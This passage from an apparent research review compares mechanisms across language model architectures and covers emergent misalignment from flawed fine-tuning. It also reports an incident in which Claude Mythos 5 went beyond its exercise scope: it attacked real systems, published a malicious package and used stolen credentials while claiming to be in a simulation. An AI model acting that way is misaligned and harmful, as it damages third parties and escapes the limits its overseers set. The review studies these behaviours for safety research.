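
In the Transformer and Based, restoring the value brings back everything, while restoring the query brings back almost nothing. In Mamba, the pattern is reversed. The remaining two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, never learned the task. This experiment suggests that Mamba and Based use different mechanisms, although both solve the task well.

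### Inside a Mamba layer

However, direct retrieval means only that the work is finished by the end of the first layer, and leaves open how that layer does it. Each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which normally spans four tokens, before its recurrence. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or reduced its span to one token, Mamba failed to learn associative recall, but a span of two tokens was enough.

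They then restored only the output of the first layer's convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the information about the key was at the next key in the list, the token right after the value. In "C 3 F", the convolution brings C and 3 together at F, with the same one-token delay that Wang and colleagues saw in a pretrained Mamba model. Arora and colleagues therefore revised their conclusion, arguing that Mamba does perform induction because it first joins the key to its value and then looks up the pair.

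Whether the architectures match depends on what the researcher compares:

| Question | Attention | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the steps? | Join the pair, then look it up | The same | The same |
| Which part joins the pair? | Attention | Short convolution | Short convolution |
| Where do key and value meet? | At the value | At the value | At the next key |
| How many layers does it take? | Two | Two | One |

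Mamba matches Based in the first two rows and differs from it in the last two. Much of the contrast in the first experiment arose because Based puts its convolution and its lookup in separate layers, while Mamba puts both in one. The description in the first row is broad, but it rules out a model that finds the earlier C first and then steps one token to the right, without ever joining the two tokens.

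Adjacent key-value pairs are also artificial. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to link "John" with "chicken", and the number of words between such pairs varies in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues therefore built a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates the text and the distance between key and value varies. The architectures mostly kept their mechanisms, and Mamba did best. But this time Mamba could learn the task without its convolution, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. In this version of Mamba, restoring the value brought back most of the performance, as in a Transformer. Removing one small component had moved Mamba to the two-layer mechanism, so the name of an architecture is not enough to predict how a model will solve a task.

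These were small models that learned a single synthetic task. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports a related mechanism in language models of both kinds. A "gather" head condenses each segment of the text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into a single token. A later "aggregate" head uses these tokens to retrieve the requested information. State space models use the same mechanism, but with smoother patterns.

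### Hybrid models

Hybrid language models combine attention layers with recurrent ones, which allows a more controlled comparison because both kinds of layer belong to the same model and learned from the same data. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran two hybrids, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, on a text. They then kept only attention's stored keys and values or only the recurrent state, and had the model answer from that.

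The models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items with only the attention store, but retrieved none with only the recurrent state. Accuracy on the language of the answer was 70 to 80% with only the recurrent state and 1% with only the attention store. When the researchers combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), an ablation study of Qwen3.5, found a similar division. Removing attention did more damage to question answering that relies on retrieval, while removing recurrence did more damage to ordinary text prediction.

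In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) traced retrieval layer by layer in twelve models, including hybrids and ordinary Transformers. Answering their prompts took two steps. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, so the answer to "Where is the ball?" is "office". In a second story, the question is about a pen, and Alice is in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall. The fact about Bob has the same position in the list as the fact about Alice in the first story.

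The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the first story into the second, at one layer at a time. If it already contains the answer, the model should lean towards "office". If it contains "Alice", the model should look her up in the new story and lean towards "garden", and if it contains only a position in the list, towards "kitchen". No account predicts "hall", so it serves as the baseline. The effect of the key is

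$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall})$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in a word's logit after the copy.

In every model, $\kappa$ rose over the layers, peaked just before a layer that contains attention, and fell across that layer, while the effect for "office" jumped. The models first identify Alice as the relevant person, and attention then maps her name to a place. The position of the peak is informative only for the five models that alternate attention with recurrent layers, since the others have attention in every layer. In Nemotron-H, one of these five, attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens.

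Recurrent layers are able to retrieve as well. In a Mamba-2 layer, writing out the recurrence gives the output at token $t$ as

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big( \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r \Big) \big( C_t^\top B_s \big)\, x_s$$

Each earlier token $s$ contributes its value $x_s$, weighted by how well its key $B_s$ matches the current query $C_t$ and by how much the memory has decayed since that token (the factors $a_r$). An attention head does the same, except that it applies a softmax and has no decay.

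To test whether hybrids use this ability, Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with the memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. In four of seven hybrids, the answer shifted towards Alice's new place. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 also showed the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model from which its developers had pruned it did not.

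This result may be compatible with the finding that hybrids retrieve nothing from the recurrent state alone. The two studies tested different models, and the shift in odds did not normally change the model's first choice, so a test that scores exact answers could miss it. Kale and colleagues also object that removing a component puts a model in a state it would not otherwise enter, which may explain some of the drop to zero. The experiment that combined two texts is less open to this objection because it left both memories in place.

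Together with the work on associative recall, these results suggest that a component's role depends on what else the model contains. Recurrence performs retrieval in a pure Mamba model, but attention performs most of it in a hybrid.

A successful intervention on several models does not always reveal a shared mechanism. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for "bottlenecks" in Mamba's activations and multiplied them by a constant. This method raised benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% in seven state space models, but it involved selecting layers and subspaces and tuning the constants separately for each model. In the original Mamba, it selected 668 of 768 subspaces, too many to be much of a bottleneck. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the models have the same internal problem.

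### Number representations and their causes in training

Researchers can also intervene on the training data and see which representations a model still learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for numbers. Earlier work had found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Transformers' vectors for number tokens. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in Mamba, in other non-Transformer models, in word vectors that predate Transformers, and in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

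A periodic pattern does not guarantee that a model can easily tell, say, odd numbers from even ones. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 5 by a single value:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In both models, the average for odd numbers is 1 higher than for even numbers, so the pattern with period 2 is equally strong. A threshold of 0.5 separates odd from even in the first model, but no threshold does in the second. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a periodic pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover the remainder.

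They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a Transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, scored 78. Mamba-2 scored 77 or 80, depending on the training algorithm. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance even though it had a stronger periodic pattern than the Transformer. Adding residual connections, which let a layer add to its input instead of replacing it, largely fixed this. Whether a model used attention or recurrence was therefore not the important difference.

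The data mattered too. When the researchers swapped numbers between texts, which broke their link to the surrounding words, the Transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the score fell to chance. The periodic pattern remained after both changes. A pattern that recurs in every architecture may therefore come from token frequencies alone, in which case it would be wrong to count it as a shared mechanism.

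These experiments identify causes in training, not in the finished network. The evidence for the Transformer and the recurrent models comes from probes, so it concerns similar geometry. Training does not always lead to the same result. Transformers that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, split over several tokens, all developed the periodic pattern, and probe performance was almost perfect. With three-digit numbers that fit in one token, the patterns varied with the random initialization and the training algorithm, and probe performance stayed near chance.

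### Diffusion models and the comparisons so far

Masked diffusion language models are a further test because they fill in masked tokens and can use the words on both sides, rather than predicting text from left to right. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), which studies how these models learn from examples in the prompt, describes mechanistic work on them as still emerging. Developers can make such a model by further training an ordinary language model, and *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines how this changes the model's circuits. This comparison is useful because the new model starts from the original's weights, so any difference between them must come from the further training.

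The table lists what recurred in the main comparisons, using the kinds of claim that a "shared mechanism" can stand for.

| Study | Models | What recurred | Kind of claim | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Three links of the IOI circuit | Components in matching roles | Which heads, and how many |
| Bhardia and colleagues | Four Qwen models | One or two heads that write the answer signal | Components in matching roles | Earlier signal in Llama and Gemma |
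| de Varda and colleagues | 13 Transformers | More overlap between formats goes with higher accuracy | A relation between circuits and behaviour | Possibly the circuits themselves |
| Arora and colleagues | Small attention, Based and Mamba models | Joining a pair, then looking it up | Same algorithm, broadly described | Components, positions and layers |
| Kale and colleagues | 12 Transformers and hybrids | Attention turns a key into an answer | Components in matching roles | Later retrieval from recurrent memory |
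| Fu and colleagues | Transformers and recurrent models | Number vectors that reveal the last digit | Similar geometry | LSTMs without residual connections |

In all of these studies, researchers repeated the same procedure in each model separately and then judged whether the results matched. No study transferred an intervention from one model to another, or measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one fully specified algorithm in several models. Measuring IIA this way would be the most direct test of whether the models share an algorithm.

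## Causes of misaligned behaviour compared across models

The comparisons so far concern narrow tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Safety researchers also want to explain dispositions, tendencies that affect a model's answers to many unrelated prompts. One is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Another is broad misalignment, in which a model gives malicious or harmful answers on many subjects. No single logit measures a disposition, so researchers usually have another language model grade the answers.

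### Prompt, activations and training data

A researcher can look for the cause of a disposition in the prompt, the model's internal state or its training data, and each requires a different intervention.

Investigators can test how a prompt affects a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and rerunning the model many times. Anthropic did this in 2026 after one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Its investigators went back to points in the transcript just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder therefore had a causal effect, but three turns were enough to weaken it.

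To test whether the internal state causes the behaviour, a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and changes the activations. The earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this by subtracting a test-awareness direction.

A researcher can test whether training data causes a behaviour by training copies of a model on datasets that differ in one respect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and whether the request gave a good reason for writing it.

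All three kinds of cause can be present at once, because training can create a disposition, an internal state can carry it, and a prompt can trigger it. But evidence about one kind of cause is not evidence about the others. For example, if removing a direction stops the behaviour, the researcher still doesn't know which training examples produced that direction.

### Emergent misalignment in different models

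Researchers call the effect that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment. How often it occurs depends heavily on the model, the training data and the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite these rates from earlier studies:

| Model | Flawed training data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight that the researchers picked afterwards | 20% |
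| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 that they fixed in advance | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | A later study's own set | About 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bad medical advice | The same set | 0 to 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | The same set | 0% |

Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the largest comparison so far, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They fine-tuned each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one.

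GPT-4o showed the effect. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

This seems to conflict with work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who reproduced emergent misalignment in models of several families and sizes, even with a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two vectors. The training data probably explain much of the difference, since Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. To test how much the format of such data matters, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with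 the code format. So a claim that a model family is immune to emergent misalignment may be true for only one dataset.

The amount of training also affects misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task before misalignment appeared, so stopping early often avoided it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that in most cases misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They tried different learning-rate schedules for a Qwen model, but none made it clearly better aligned without making it fit the flawed data less well. The two results may be compatible, because the loss can keep falling after a model's score on the task has levelled off.

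### Which questions the misalignment reaches

Misalignment spreads to some questions more than others. Li and colleagues took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and ran them through six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families before any flawed fine-tuning. They measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73.

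The figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning and explained 20 to 50% of the variance. The correlation with distance may also be confounded, because for the three advice datasets the closer prompts were more open-ended, which leaves a model more room to say something malicious. For insecure code, the closer prompts were not more open-ended, and the correlation still held.

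*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern by changing the topic and the task separately. Misalignment carried over well to new topics when the task stayed the same, but fell sharply when the task changed, even on similar topics. These results make emergent misalignment look more like ordinary generalisation from examples, but they don't explain why a model generalises from bad car advice to robbing a bank. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for separating eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, describes that question as open.

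### Computing and testing a steering direction

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency that the model already represents internally. To look for it, researchers compute a steering direction. In the version that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses, they take 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned response, and average the residual stream over the tokens of every response. The direction at a given layer is the average difference:

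$$v = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \big( \bar h_i^{\text{mis}} - \bar h_i^{\text{al}} \big)$$

If the activations average (4, 1) over the misaligned responses and (1, 2) over the aligned ones, then $v = (3, -1)$. To test the direction, researchers replace $h$ with $h - \alpha v$ in the misaligned model and check whether it behaves better, or add $\alpha v$ to the original model and check whether it behaves worse. They also need to check that the answers remain coherent and that a random direction of the same length doesn't have the same effect. Without these checks, the improvement may only reflect general damage to the model.

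A direction $v$ can pass these tests and still represent more than misalignment. If the misaligned responses are also shorter or ruder, $v$ will reflect length or rudeness too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* therefore uses its direction to trace components but not to measure misalignment.

### The persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to search for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, while good advice in the same fields did not.

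The researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training data. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much each one's average activation rose after the flawed fine-tuning. They then added the direction for each of the top 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making too many answers incoherent. They named the most effective feature "toxic persona".

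The researchers selected these ten directions because adding them causes misalignment, so that effect is expected. Subtracting the toxic persona direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is a more independent result. The feature was also active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. They note that earlier researchers had also linked refusal to a small number of directions in activation space.

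A reinforcement learning experiment also hinted that the tendency existed before the training. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

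*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this idea more directly by extracting the suspected directions before flawed fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead reduced broad misalignment only to 26.6%.

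Li and colleagues reject the persona account. They found that after fine-tuning, the malice of a model's answers depended on how close the question was to the fine-tuning data, but when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, it did not. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to a different character for every question. But fine-tuning could still activate a persona feature more strongly on some prompts than on others.

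### Convergence within one base model

All the misaligned GPT-4o models came from the same base model, so they began with the same weights and the same coordinates. The best-known evidence for a common misalignment direction also comes from models that share a base model. Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on different datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. They also used the direction from one fine-tune to reduce misalignment in others.

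Li and colleagues found that this convergence depends on the format of the data. They computed directions for one Olmo and one Qwen model after fine-tuning on different datasets, including an "aesthetic" dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
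| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

A low similarity between directions is ambiguous, because each direction also contains features of the format, which could hide a shared component. An intervention by Li and colleagues gives more convincing evidence. Removing the insecure-code Olmo model's direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Even fine-tunes of the same base model therefore do not always share a direction that researchers can use to correct them all.

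### Carrying a direction to another model

Between families the question is harder to test, because researchers first need a map between the two activation spaces. To get one, they run both models on the same texts and fit a linear function, $h_B \approx M h_A + b$. A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset $b$ cancels:

$$(M h + b) - (M h' + b) = M(h - h')$$

The direction to use in model B is therefore $Mv$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that a probe has to transfer differently. Suppose model B's activations match model A's except that the first coordinate is doubled. The steering direction (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1). But a probe that adds A's two coordinates has to halve B's first coordinate to give the same score, so its weights become (0.5, 1). Probes and steering directions follow the same rule only if the map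 is a pure rotation.

Steering directions often transfer between models of the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred them from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one, where they had similar effects in most cases. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) did the same from a smaller model to a larger one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested two Gemma models, using directions that change the language of the answer. After the transfer, these worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

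In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested the transfer across model families. He fine-tuned four small models, from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma families, on the same insecure code. He then counted how many of 115 answers to non-coding prompts contained or referred to code. The table gives this count before and after subtracting an activation direction.

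| Steered model | Its own direction | Most effective direction from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 → 32 | 70 → 27 (from Gemma) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 → 32 | 79 → 33 (from Qwen) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 → 17 | 55 → 30 (from Qwen) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 → 28 | None worked |

The transferred directions failed the control test, although for Qwen and Llama they look about as good as the models' own. In all six pairs where the transfer reduced the count, a random direction of the same length, or one at right angles to the transferred direction, had a comparable effect. The models' own directions passed this test, except for a borderline result in Gemma. Syed concludes that the target models may simply be sensitive to disturbance. The transferred directions may also have been longer than the models' own, and large changes can take activations outside their natural range.

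The count is also a poor measure of misalignment, because a model can stop writing unwanted code and still give malicious advice. Oddly, fine-tuning on secure code gave a direction with an effect size of exactly zero, although any fine-tuning should shift the activations a little. In the one other cross-family attempt Syed mentions, researchers used a crosscoder to transfer sycophancy directions between Llama and Qwen, but without random controls.

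The evidence for a common misalignment direction comes from models fine-tuned from the same base model. Emergently misaligned behaviour appears in several model families, but none of these experiments shows that it has the same internal cause in each.

### Anthropic's investigation of a real incident

In these experiments, the researchers caused the misalignment themselves and knew which data had produced it. But companies increasingly have to explain behaviour that nobody intended. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team made this change partly because of a series of real incidents, and partly because models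 increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less.

Anthropic had practised such investigations before. In a blind exercise, it trained a model with a hidden sycophantic objective, showed four teams one of the 52 resulting behaviours and asked them for the root cause. Unlike in the Mythos 5 incident, somebody already knew the right answer.

Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to open a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed the attack to this apparent belief, but in a later assessment it withdrew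 that explanation as too strong.

The clearest results came from the prompt experiments, in which investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the long transcript led it to interpret the evidence differently.

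The investigators also strengthened the evidence that the target might be real, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated one. Its stated belief was therefore not the main cause of its actions. These tests are limited because the reruns start partway through, and the model may continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript.

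The internal evidence was weak. The main tool was the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, and the descriptions are sometimes made up. In the incident, the tool's output suggested that the model's statements may have been more confident than its internal state. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. They asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and agents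 with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

The investigators found no single root cause in the training data. They looked for biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way around a rule or explains away inconvenient evidence. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, so training did not seem to reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated. It was right about the environment, but Anthropic suspects that training in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure.

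In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the models' training differed in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate one cause either.

The most informative test changed the training. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. It had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new version. The exercises probably reduce biased reasoning, but they may not be the only difference between the two models, because the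 released model's training had also included a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The result does not explain where the biased reasoning came from, since training can reduce a behaviour without removing its original cause.

Anthropic measured this improvement on scenarios it had not used in training. This matters because, in other Anthropic experiments, training models on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a misalignment test improved their scores on that test, but separate audits found no reduction in misalignment.

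## From the models tested to models in general

The largest causal comparisons so far cover about a dozen pretrained language models. A claim about models in general also covers models that nobody has examined, including ones that don't exist yet. Researchers can try to support such a claim with a theoretical argument that well-trained models must end up alike, or they can treat the tested models as a sample and work out how much they can infer from it about the rest.

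### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues give the best-known version of the theoretical argument, which has four premises:

1. Different models learn from the same world and face many of the same tasks.
2. The more tasks a model has to do well, the fewer internal representations will work for all of them.
3. Larger models are more likely to reach one of these few representations.
4. When several solutions fit the data, training favours simple ones.

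If all four are true, capable models should come to represent things alike, whatever their design.

The premise about a shared world has some mathematics behind it. Huh and colleagues imagine a world of separate events, which pictures and texts record in different ways. They consider models that learn which observations tend to occur together. For two observations $a$ and $b$, the dot product of the model's vectors approaches, up to a constant,

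$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

The pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ if $b$ makes $a$ four times as likely, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Recording the same events in words instead of pictures leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same similarities. To check this, Huh and colleagues compared how often colours occur together in images and in text. Both sets of frequencies roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

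The derivation requires every recording to preserve all the information about an event, but real recordings do not. Huh and colleagues concede, for example, that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this kind of learning, two learners with different training objectives agree on which distances are larger but not on their values. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in the simplified model, but results from trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of them.

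### Few solutions to hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer the most precise defence of the idea that hard tasks have few solutions. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units match, apart from their order and scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the share of the first network's units with an exact match in the earlier layer is at least

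$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the layer's width and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity any network of that design needs there to solve the task. The reason is that a typical unit outputs zero for all negative inputs, so its output has a bend at zero. A linear map cannot remove that bend, so the bends of the two networks have to coincide.

According to a second theorem, two minimal solutions that are weakly aligned at the last layer are also aligned at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is "probably inevitable" for sufficiently hard tasks.

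The bound depends on the minimal number of units a task needs. If that number is 80, the bound guarantees that 80% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 8% in a layer of 1,000. Nobody knows how many units predicting text requires, so the bound for a language model could be close to zero. The theorems also apply only to networks with similar layered designs, so they do not cover a comparison between a Transformer and a Mamba model.

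Difficulty may not be enough for convergence either. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) presents a theorem in which convergence depends on having diverse tasks that together cover every dimension of the underlying data.

The many solutions that researchers have found in small networks are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because most of those networks had a single easy task, and the premise predicts many solutions in that case. But circuit research also concerns narrow behaviours. Even though a language model has to do thousands of things well, it may be able to compare two numbers in any of several ways without affecting the rest. Having to do many tasks could determine the broad layout of its representations without determining such details.

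### Size, architecture and simplicity

The premise about size assumes that there is one best representation that larger models of every design can learn. But a larger model can also fit the same data in more ways, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so they also need the premise about simplicity.

Some architectures cannot implement certain solutions. A state space model carries forward a fixed number of bits, say a million. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token of random text takes about 16.6 bits to record. Beyond roughly 60,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than states, so some pairs of texts leave the model in the same state, and it cannot repeat both correctly. A larger state raises this limit but does not remove it. A Transformer's memory grows with the text, so it can use a method of exact recall that no model with a fixed-size state can match on texts of every length.

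Evidence about simplicity comes mostly from recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how different networks can arrive at effectively the same minimal solution. Varying the architecture sometimes gives representations that look distinct but implement the same underlying dynamics. This supports the premise, but a mechanism may instead recur because researchers all use similar training methods, even though the task allows other mechanisms. In one study the paper cites, many networks trained on the same decision task covered only one part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

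Training doesn't always lead to one solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task and one loss function, although most runs produced a largely independent group of neurons responsible for the slowest rhythm. Which solution counts as simple also depends on the network's design, as the clock and pizza algorithms illustrate.

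The argument gives a reason to expect some convergence among large, general models, mainly in their broad representations, but much less reason to expect the same circuit for a given task. Chughtai and colleagues consider a moderate position possible for real tasks, in which each network learns a selection of features from a fixed list.

### Why the tested models are not independent

If theory cannot settle the question, the number of models tested matters, but a simple count overstates the evidence because the models are not independent. Most language models learn from overlapping copies of the public web and have similar Transformer designs. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, which determines, for example, whether a number is one token or several. Some models are made by fine-tuning or pruning others. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs,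 so the two can share habits even if their designs differ.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such dependence in behaviour by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so models from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

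More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern of similar errors among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests that shared web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may explain this. These figures concern outputs, so they do not measure how similar the models' mechanisms are. The similar errors could come from either common ancestry or the convergence that Huh and colleagues predict.

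### Twelve models that count as three and a half

Statisticians correct for dependence by calculating an effective sample size. Suppose a researcher measures the same quantity, such as the effect of a patch, in $n$ models from equal families of $m$. If two models in the same family have a correlation of $\rho$ and the families are independent, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

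where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between individual models. This is the variance one would get from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

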